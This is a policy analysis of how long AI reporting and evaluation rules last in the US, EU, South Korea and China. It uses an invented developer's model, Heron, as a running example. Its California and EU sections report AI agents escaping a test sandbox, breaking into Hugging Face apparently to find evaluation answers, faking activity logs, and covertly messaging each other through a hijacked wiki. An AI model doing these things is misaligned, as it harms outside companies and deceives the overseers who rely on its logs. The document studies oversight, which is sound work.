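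The cost to each filer doesn't explain much about which rules last either. The ownership report was the cheapest of the federal duties for a typical company. The greenhouse gas programme is among the most expensive, yet many companies defended it. The number of filers may matter more. The ownership report imposed a small cost on 32 million companies and irritated many voters, which a reporting duty on a few AI developers would not do.

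A rule's age is a better explanation, if age is measured from when people begin to receive data. The ownership act and the crash order were both about four years old in spring 2025, but NHTSA's investigators had received reports for almost all of that time, while the ownership database had operated for barely a year. Long use did not, however, prevent the attacks on the toxic-release and greenhouse gas programmes, which were both well over a decade old. Users with years of data had more to lose and more reason to protest, but they lacked the power to stop EPA from acting.

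The number of organised users also explains only some of the cases. Breach notices and toxic-release reports had many users and survived, while ownership reports had few and mostly disappeared. But the crash order survived a hostile period with little organised support outside the agency. EPA stopped collecting new greenhouse gas reports for nearly a year, even though oil companies, environmentalists and politicians in both parties supported the programme.

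Whether the data's users work inside or outside the agency may explain both exceptions. NHTSA relied on the crash reports for its own investigations, so the officials deciding whether to keep the order would have lost something by ending it. EPA said it did not use most of the greenhouse gas data, and the people who did had to persuade it from outside, through comments, lawsuits and letters from senators. Outside users of the toxic-release data eventually won, but only after Congress and the presidency had changed hands. On this reading, a reporting duty is safest when the agency that receives the reports needs them for its everyday work. Six cases can't establish that, and an agency's leaders can always decide they no longer want the information.

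Outside users of incident reports still matter when an agency loses interest, but they need published information. The cases differ on whether secrecy helps. Confidentiality encouraged Danish air traffic controllers to report, while the Toxics Release Inventory gained defenders because its data were public. NASA gets some of both benefits by publishing individual accounts of near misses without names, which lets researchers study what went wrong. California's pooled yearly summaries of AI incidents will give outsiders much less information.

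## The record of AI rules in the United States since 2023

No American AI rule is old enough to show whether it can last ten years, but several have already faced a government that wanted to remove them. The federal duty on developers was the first to be removed.

### The federal reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department was using the act to compel these reports.

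In September 2024, the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His administration cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The requirement had lasted about a year.

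Finishing the regulation might not have saved it, because the new Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to cancel any rule issued since about August 2024. To avoid this, the department needed to finish within nine months of the order, but it took more than ten just to publish a proposal. A later president could restore the reporting duty with another order, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

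The order's computing threshold has outlasted its reporting duty. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and so did the House draft of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawmakers could have picked another number, so the order probably influenced later AI legislation despite its early revocation.

### What the next administration kept

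The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test models with their developers' consent. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it running. A few weeks after Trump's election, Leicht (2024) had argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that Biden's order was in danger. He considered testing institutes a better investment than early regulation because they provoke little opposition when governments create them, but he thought the American institute's link to the order put it at risk. He was right about the order, and the institute has done better than he feared. But developers don't have to let CAISI test their models, so its survival is weak evidence that a compulsory test would last.

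CAISI has no statute of its own and no expiry date. According to Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the June draft in the House would have given it a statute and $100 million a year for three years, but would have ended its authorities three years after enactment.

Federal agencies' inventories of their own AI systems have lasted longer than any duty on developers. The first Trump administration ordered agencies to compile them in December 2020, and the requirement has since survived two changes of president. In a 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration added duties to tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, let them opt out, provide human review and hear appeals. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and opt-out, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and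 colleagues (2026) in *Between Niti and Nyaya*.

Congress had also written the inventories into a statute in 2022, which may have helped protect them. The other duties had no statutory backing. Human review and appeals still survived a hostile rewrite that removed notice and opt-out, even though all four duties came from the same memorandum.

Agencies can also neglect a requirement that is still in force. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify, from public records, the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public record.

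### Voluntary reviews and a signed accord

On June 2, 2026, less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to show the government their models before release. Developers can give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The order also gave agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days to improve their own cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

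Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is about to release a successor to Heron. Under Biden's order, it would have had to send its test results to the Commerce Department. Under Trump's order, officials can examine the model themselves for a month and could learn much more, but Larkfield can refuse and release the model immediately. Officials are therefore most likely to miss the developers they have most reason to worry about.

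The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 308-word document that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, is also voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the controls work, and accept independent audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As written, the audit commitment goes further than anything California or New York requires, but the accord has no penalties. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law".

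Earlier voluntary commitments have not lasted well. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July on an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. All four companies, or their parents, signed the accord two months later.

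The accord could still gain some legal force through the courts. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an AI system injured someone, a judge might ask why its developer had skipped an audit that its largest competitors had promised to undergo. That would require a lawsuit and a sympathetic court, and it would come too late to prevent the injury.

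The administration may still propose something firmer. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

### Colorado's act, replaced before it began

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. The law aimed to prevent discrimination and covered AI systems that companies use for consequential decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. It did not regulate frontier models as such.

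The act required both evaluation and incident reporting. A company using such a system had to assess the system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change, and review it every year for signs of discrimination. Developers had to tell their customers how they had evaluated the system. If a developer or user discovered that a system had discriminated against people, it had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days.

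Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act and urged legislators to change it before it took effect. Its duties were to start on February 1, 2026, but the legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026, at a special session in August 2025. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, 47 days before the new start date, so nobody had to complete an assessment or file a report under the original act.

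Broadband Breakfast describes the replacement as "notice-based", meaning that it relies mainly on telling people about the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that many safety and testing requirements had gone. That complaint best fits the impact assessments and yearly reviews, which were the original act's main evaluation duties. A rejected job applicant can learn from a notice that software was involved, but a notice requirement doesn't make anybody check whether the software rejects too many applicants of one race.

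There seems to be no public estimate of what companies had spent on compliance by then. Some large employers and banks had probably paid lawyers to prepare. But the governor had doubts from the first day and the legislature had already delayed the act once, so companies had good reason to wait. Like Larkfield when it expected repeal, those that waited had no sunk costs to soften their opposition.

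### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. In more than three years, the city has not repealed or narrowed the law.

Few employers seem to obey it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Staff of New York's state comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to an audit published in December 2025.

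Even a perfect audit would have limited consequences, because the law requires employers to measure and publish differences between groups but not to correct them. Gaikwad and colleagues also note this gap. Employers who can decide that the law doesn't apply to them have little reason to pay for a campaign against it. The research on fading attention would predict this pattern.

### California's frontier law in its first year

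California's SB 53 was the state's second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers and a means of shutting down their models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, accepted a narrower law the next year. To reduce opposition, legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Removing that power makes coverage harder to update, but it also prevents a hostile attorney general from narrowing the law alone.

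Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the governor's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a secure portal where developers can file incident reports and their regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The public can also report incidents there. Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received.

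#### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI published an account on July 21.

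California did not treat this as a reportable incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to a CalMatters transcript. He added that everything the state knew about this and similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems came from voluntary disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number.

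SB 53 might have applied to the break-in, although the hearing suggested that it did not. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was well below $1 billion, which rules out three of the act's four kinds of incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the break-in may have met at least one part of this definition, but is much less sure that it met all of it.

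The act's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it did. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This resembles Heron's falsified logs, which Larkfield had to report. It is less clear whether OpenAI's incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the agents broke into another company without anyone asking them to, which is at least some evidence of a higher risk.

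The fourth category received little attention in Sacramento. The committee's background paper leaves it out of its summary of the act, and Bauer-Kahan asked Snow only about size, deaths, injuries and money. Cal OES may have considered deception privately and rejected it. If Cal OES's reading becomes settled practice, SB 53 will require fewer reports than its text could support, even though no legislator voted to narrow it. A later official could just as easily adopt the broader reading.

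The office told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since a small staff could not read a report on every stolen password. But the law was intended to give officials early warning of dangerous models, and it produced no report when several hundred AI agents attacked an outside company. This failure came from the law's original design and the state's interpretation of it, so a study of rollbacks would not record it.

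Wiener was defending his own bill when he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but its text supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. The state might also have learned more from the audits the bill would have required. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, investigate the break-in, but only for an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A developer would find it harder to impose such limits on an auditor acting under a statute.

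#### Reports, staff and enforcement

In August, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Cal OES appeared to be only partly ready to handle a report. Snow told the hearing that staff had briefed developers on their reporting obligations after the incidents but were still writing standard procedures for deciding how to respond and which agencies to involve.

The office has since gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has joined it from Oxford, according to the list of contributors that Ziosi and colleagues published in November. Another co-author has moved to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers now works at OpenAI. California is therefore competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of specialists. Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which is consistent with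 what happened in July.

No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to be public. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to California laws in general and doesn't name SB 53. Bonta may be relying on powers he had before 2026, in which case the state could have made its strongest response so far to a frontier AI incident without its frontier AI law.

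Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check the documents that developers must publish but not the confidential filings. The first yearly incident summary, due in January 2027, should at least show whether any incidents were reported. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the attorney general must also publish a yearly summary of employees' whistleblower reports under the act, starting on the same date.

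The break-in has created pressure to strengthen the act. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to cover behaviour that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Snow offered to work with the legislature if the thresholds needed to change.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

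Most duties under New York's RAISE Act begin on January 1, 2027. Since its March 2026 amendment, the act has closely followed California's law, but it also requires large developers to keep their ownership and business details on file with the state. This gives New York's office a list of the companies it oversees, while California must rely on developers to recognise that they are covered.

Illinois's SB 315 has a similar register and the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's law. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, the same as New York's and three times California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 315, like California's law, not only bans retaliation against whistleblowers but also requires developers to tell employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. This could matter a good deal for incident reporting, since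 an engineer may be the only person outside management who knows that an incident happened.

Illinois has no system for licensing the auditors that developers must hire starting in 2028. Developers can therefore choose a firm whose competence and independence the state has not checked. The lack of licensing makes the audit requirement easier to put into effect, but it also makes it more likely that a weak audit will satisfy it.

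Other states have considered rules for AI auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill, in its original form, would have required developers to hire an auditor. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers in 2026 but settled for SB 384, which orders a study of the idea.

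These bills don't require testing, but they could still affect how durable mandatory rules are. Licensed auditors would have a recognised profession to defend and a reason to lobby for compulsory audits. But until audits are compulsory, they might have too few clients to form much of a profession. SB 813 was meant to solve this by offering developers legal protection, which could attract clients quickly but could also lead developers to choose the least demanding certifier.

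### How much legal form explains

If legal form decided how long AI rules last, executive orders should have disappeared and statutes should have survived.

| Rule | Legal form | Duties began | Main attack | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under Order 14110 | Executive order | Early 2024 | New president | Revoked |
| Agencies' AI inventories | Executive order, later also a statute | After December 2020 | None serious | In force |
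| Notice and opt-out for agencies' AI | White House memorandum | After March 2024 | New president | Removed |
| Appeals and human review for agencies' AI | White House memorandum | After March 2024 | New president | Largely kept |
| New York City hiring audits | City law | July 2023 | None serious | In force, weakly enforced |
| Colorado's 2024 act | State statute | Never | Lawsuits and the state legislature | Replaced |
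| California's SB 53 | State statute | January 2026 | Federal pressure | In force, no known enforcement |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Mostly January 2027 | Federal pressure | Amended, mostly not begun |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | Audits from 2028 | Federal pressure | Audits not begun |

The record doesn't follow that pattern closely. The inventories began with an executive order and have lasted six years, while Colorado's statute did not survive to its effective date. Trump revoked Biden's order at once, but he had campaigned against it, whereas he had ordered the inventories himself.

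Legal form does help explain which politicians were able to remove a rule. Trump ended the federal reporting duty with one signature, but he could not remove a state law that way. Colorado's act was a state statute, which gave it considerable protection against a hostile president but very little against a governor and legislature who had come to regret it and had the power to remove it.

Federal pressure probably had some influence in Colorado, but the legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before the Justice Department went to court. Opposition within the state was enough to delay it. The legislature might not have replaced the act in its 2026 session without the lawsuits, but this can't be tested.

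California's law has so far not been replaced as Colorado's was, and several differences could explain why. Colorado's act covered employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, any of whom could complain to a local legislator, while SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. Colorado's act also left more than 20 months between its signing and its first duty, compared with three in California. Polis had doubts about his state's act from the start, whereas Newsom negotiated SB 53 and still defends it. With only one replaced law and one that has survived for a year, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. I read the theory as suggesting that it was breadth, because thousands of businesses had a reason to oppose Colorado's act and almost nobody yet had a reason to defend it.

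The burden on companies explains the pattern in the table at least as well as legal form does. The inventory, appeal and human-review duties apply to government agencies. Of the duties on companies, two have ended, one is weakly enforced, and two have mostly not started. The other, SB 53, has cost developers little because it requires no audit and has led to no known fine. Biden's order fits this explanation poorly, since any company that could afford to train a frontier model could easily afford to file reports. The order ended because it had become a symbol in a presidential campaign.

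No state government has yet tried to repeal its own frontier AI law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Cal OES will then answer to his successor. A governor who lost interest in SB 53 could leave the incident-reporting portal open but stop assigning anyone to read the reports, without a vote by the legislature.

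## The record of AI rules in the European Union and East Asia

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. The act contains two sets of evaluation and incident-reporting duties. One set started on schedule in August 2025. The EU postponed the other in July 2026, six days before its first duties were due to begin.

### Two sets of duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) treats AI models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as Larkfield's Heron, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

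Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. There is no revenue test. The company must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

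The act doesn't specify how many days that is, but a voluntary code of practice does: two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. Signatories also commit to using outside evaluators in most cases.

The other set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. Some stand alone, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, and others are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The maker must assess the system against the act's requirements before selling it. Most makers of stand-alone systems can do this without an outside assessor. After the sale, makers have up to 15 days under Article 73 to report a serious incident to a national authority, and less time if someone dies or infrastructure fails.

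| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and reporting for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

If Larkfield sold Heron in Europe, Article 55 would cover one incident that California's law did not. Heron's break-in at another firm in May cost $40 million and hurt nobody. It would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which Larkfield would have to report within five days under the code. It is less clear whether the European rules would cover the falsified logs in June. California requires a report because the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, but the European deadlines depend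 mostly on harm that has happened or probably happened, and nobody had been harmed.

### From a refusal to a postponement

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both sets of duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. On November 19 the Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone the high-risk duties.

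The Commission still supported the rules for AI models, which had already begun to apply. It argued for delaying the high-risk duties largely because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and some member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. The final law, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the same reasons and adds that these gaps had made compliance costlier than expected. National governments had therefore helped create a reason for the delay by being slow to implement the original law.

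AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a commentary on AI policy, traces the bill to two reports on European competitiveness, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, which blamed regulation for holding the economy back. In November 2025, more than 100 civil-society groups attacked the Commission's whole package of digital amendments as a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data-protection authorities accepted some simplification but objected to several of the cuts.

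The critics didn't stop the delay, but in some places the final law weakens the rules less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The final law keeps this requirement but reduces the information companies must provide. The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI. Under the final law, companies must still support such training but don't have to guarantee any level of knowledge.

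Other provisions reduce coverage. A component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Most of the act no longer applies to AI in machinery, which falls under the EU's machinery law instead. The Commission must write equivalent requirements under that law, including incident reporting, to apply by August 2, 2028. It may also limit some high-risk requirements for other products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

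The delay itself reduces coverage too. Under the act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Suppose two companies sell hiring software. One spent €500,000 preparing for August 2026, while the other guessed that a delay was coming and spent nothing. The second company can now launch a product as late as November 2027 and sell the same version for years without assessing it. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but each of them is more than a 16-month wait. (Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

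The amendment left Articles 55 and 73 unchanged. On a plain reading, Article 73's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has applied since August 2026, but companies have nothing to report under it yet because the provisions that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice in a way that gave it general validity across the EU. Such an approval could have supported Article 55.

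The same law strengthened enforcement. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and powers to enter premises, copy records, demand access to systems and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, which seems right given how much of the act it left in force.

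### Three institutions and eight months

An EU regulation binds companies in every member state directly, so only the EU can repeal it, not a national parliament. Three institutions have to take part. The Commission has to propose the change, because the European Parliament can ask for a bill but generally can't introduce one. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the same text. Approval in the Council normally takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and four governments with more than 35% of the population can block the change.

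The AI amendment went through this procedure quickly. The Council took its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the Parliament's amendments of March 26. Member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise on May 13, the Parliament adopted it on June 16, and the Council followed on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, 250 days after the Commission proposed it.

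Even that was nearly too slow. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says the regulation was published "at the very last minute". If it had been published a week later, the duties would have begun on August 2 without the standards or some of the supervisors they depended on. Until the summer, companies had to plan both for that start date and for a delay.

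A hostile government in one country therefore can't revoke the AI Act on its own, as President Trump revoked Biden's order. But the procedure also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the Commission wanted Article 55 to state clearly that companies must report deception that has caused no harm, it would need the same three-way agreement, and reopening the article would let others propose weakening it.

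Some parts of the act are easier to change. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Raising the threshold could release most developers from Article 55 without a new law. The Commission can issue guidance even more easily, and it can decline to open cases.

A change of party is also a poor predictor of when the EU will act. The Commission proposed both the AI Act in 2021 and the delay in 2025 under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen.

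### Enforcement of the model duties

For the first year that the duties on AI models applied, the Commission could not punish violations and relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the Commission welcoming OpenAI's offer of access to a hacking model. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

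It used the first of these powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them by August 26, so the earlier date looks right. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to the Swiss news report *KI-Angriffe*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese firms had also received requests.

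#### The first incident reports

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the European Commission. In the spring of 2026 its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says outside researchers discovered this. The company confirmed the incident on September 5, and two days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received a report. He would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

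Regnier also said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies. This suggests that somebody in Brussels reads them. Nobody outside California's government can tell whether the reports there are read.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

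It is also unclear whether the EU's rules cover unreleased models. TNW points out that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies briefed them on their summer hacking incidents before making them public. The briefings were useful, but if Article 55 doesn't cover internal models, companies can stop giving briefings about them.

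#### Requests, but no order or fine

The Commission contacted both companies again in the autumn. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the problem of unreleased models by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

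By then the Commission had announced no corrective order or fine under Article 55. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must hear a company's defence first, so this isn't yet evidence of neglect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also faces pressure against strict enforcement. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

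Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show compliance in some other way and has not committed to the code's deadlines.

The AI Office has also opened channels through which it could learn what companies leave out. Employees can report anonymously, and businesses that build on another company's model can complain if the developer breaks the rules, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The general complaints form doesn't cover the duties on models, so the public can't use it to flag suspected unreported incidents. The Office therefore still relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. Uuk summarises an open letter asking the EU to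 build the capacity to verify those claims.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed the National Assembly in December 2024 with almost no opposition and took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't set a deadline for reporting each incident. It also sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending.

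Between the act's passage and its start date, Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party replaced the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol as president of South Korea. In 2025 a legislator from Lee's party proposed postponing the regulatory duties for three years, but the act took effect on time. The change of president is a weak test of durability because Lee's party already held the majority in the Assembly that passed the act.

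Lee's government kept the start date and softened enforcement instead. It promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no model anywhere yet met its full definition of a high-performance system, which includes criteria besides computing power, so the testing duty was in force but did not yet apply to any model.

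China has required companies to file details of influential recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, since March 2022. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could sway public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard for this assessment, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

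These tests mostly cover content, including political content, rather than whether a model can hack a bank or help with a weapon. A company can't lawfully launch a covered service without completing the process, and in that respect the Chinese rule resembles American drug approval more than California's SB 53. The regulator had registered more than 700 generative services by the end of 2025.

General cybersecurity rules cover incident reporting. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The rules apply to whoever runs the affected network, so the victim of Heron's May break-in would have had to report it, but Larkfield might not have.

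China's filing duty has lasted more than four years, longer than any comparable duty in the West, but no rival party has had the chance to remove it. Its survival shows that a regulator can run such a scheme for years and that companies will adapt to it, but provides very little evidence about what would happen after an election. The government can also soften its own rules quietly, as it did in 2023 when it dropped or relaxed several demands between the draft and final chatbot rules.

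### Whether delay leads to repeal

Colorado postponed its AI Act and then replaced it before anyone had to comply, which suggests that a delay may be a sign that a rule won't last. The European record is more mixed. The year without enforcement of the duties on AI models ended on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first requests 22 days later. However, the EU had written that year into the act from the beginning, so companies had no reason to expect an extension.

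Unplanned delays to EU rules in other fields have had different outcomes. In 2020 the EU postponed its new medical-device rules by a year because of the pandemic, and they began in 2021. It later gave makers of older devices several more years, partly because there were too few approved assessors. In April 2025 it postponed reporting duties for companies that had not yet started filing sustainability reports, and within a year it had removed most companies from the law. Two well-known cases are too few to show which outcome is more likely, but the difference in the stated reasons may matter. A shortage of assessors can end during a delay, but more time doesn't address the complaint that a law burdens too many companies.

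The AI amendment gives both kinds of reason. So far, officials have acted as if the high-risk duties will begin. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make from December 2027, and asked for comments by mid-January. The amendment also sets two fixed start dates, both before the next European elections in 2029, and requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time.

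On this evidence, the delay looks more like a way of keeping the high-risk duties, though with narrower coverage, than a first step towards repealing them. Companies have also learned from it that they can benefit from waiting.

If a second postponement moved as fast as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before December 2. If the standards are nearly ready by then and the Commission still proposes more time, missing standards will no longer explain the delay.

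## Evidence on who now defends and who opposes AI rules

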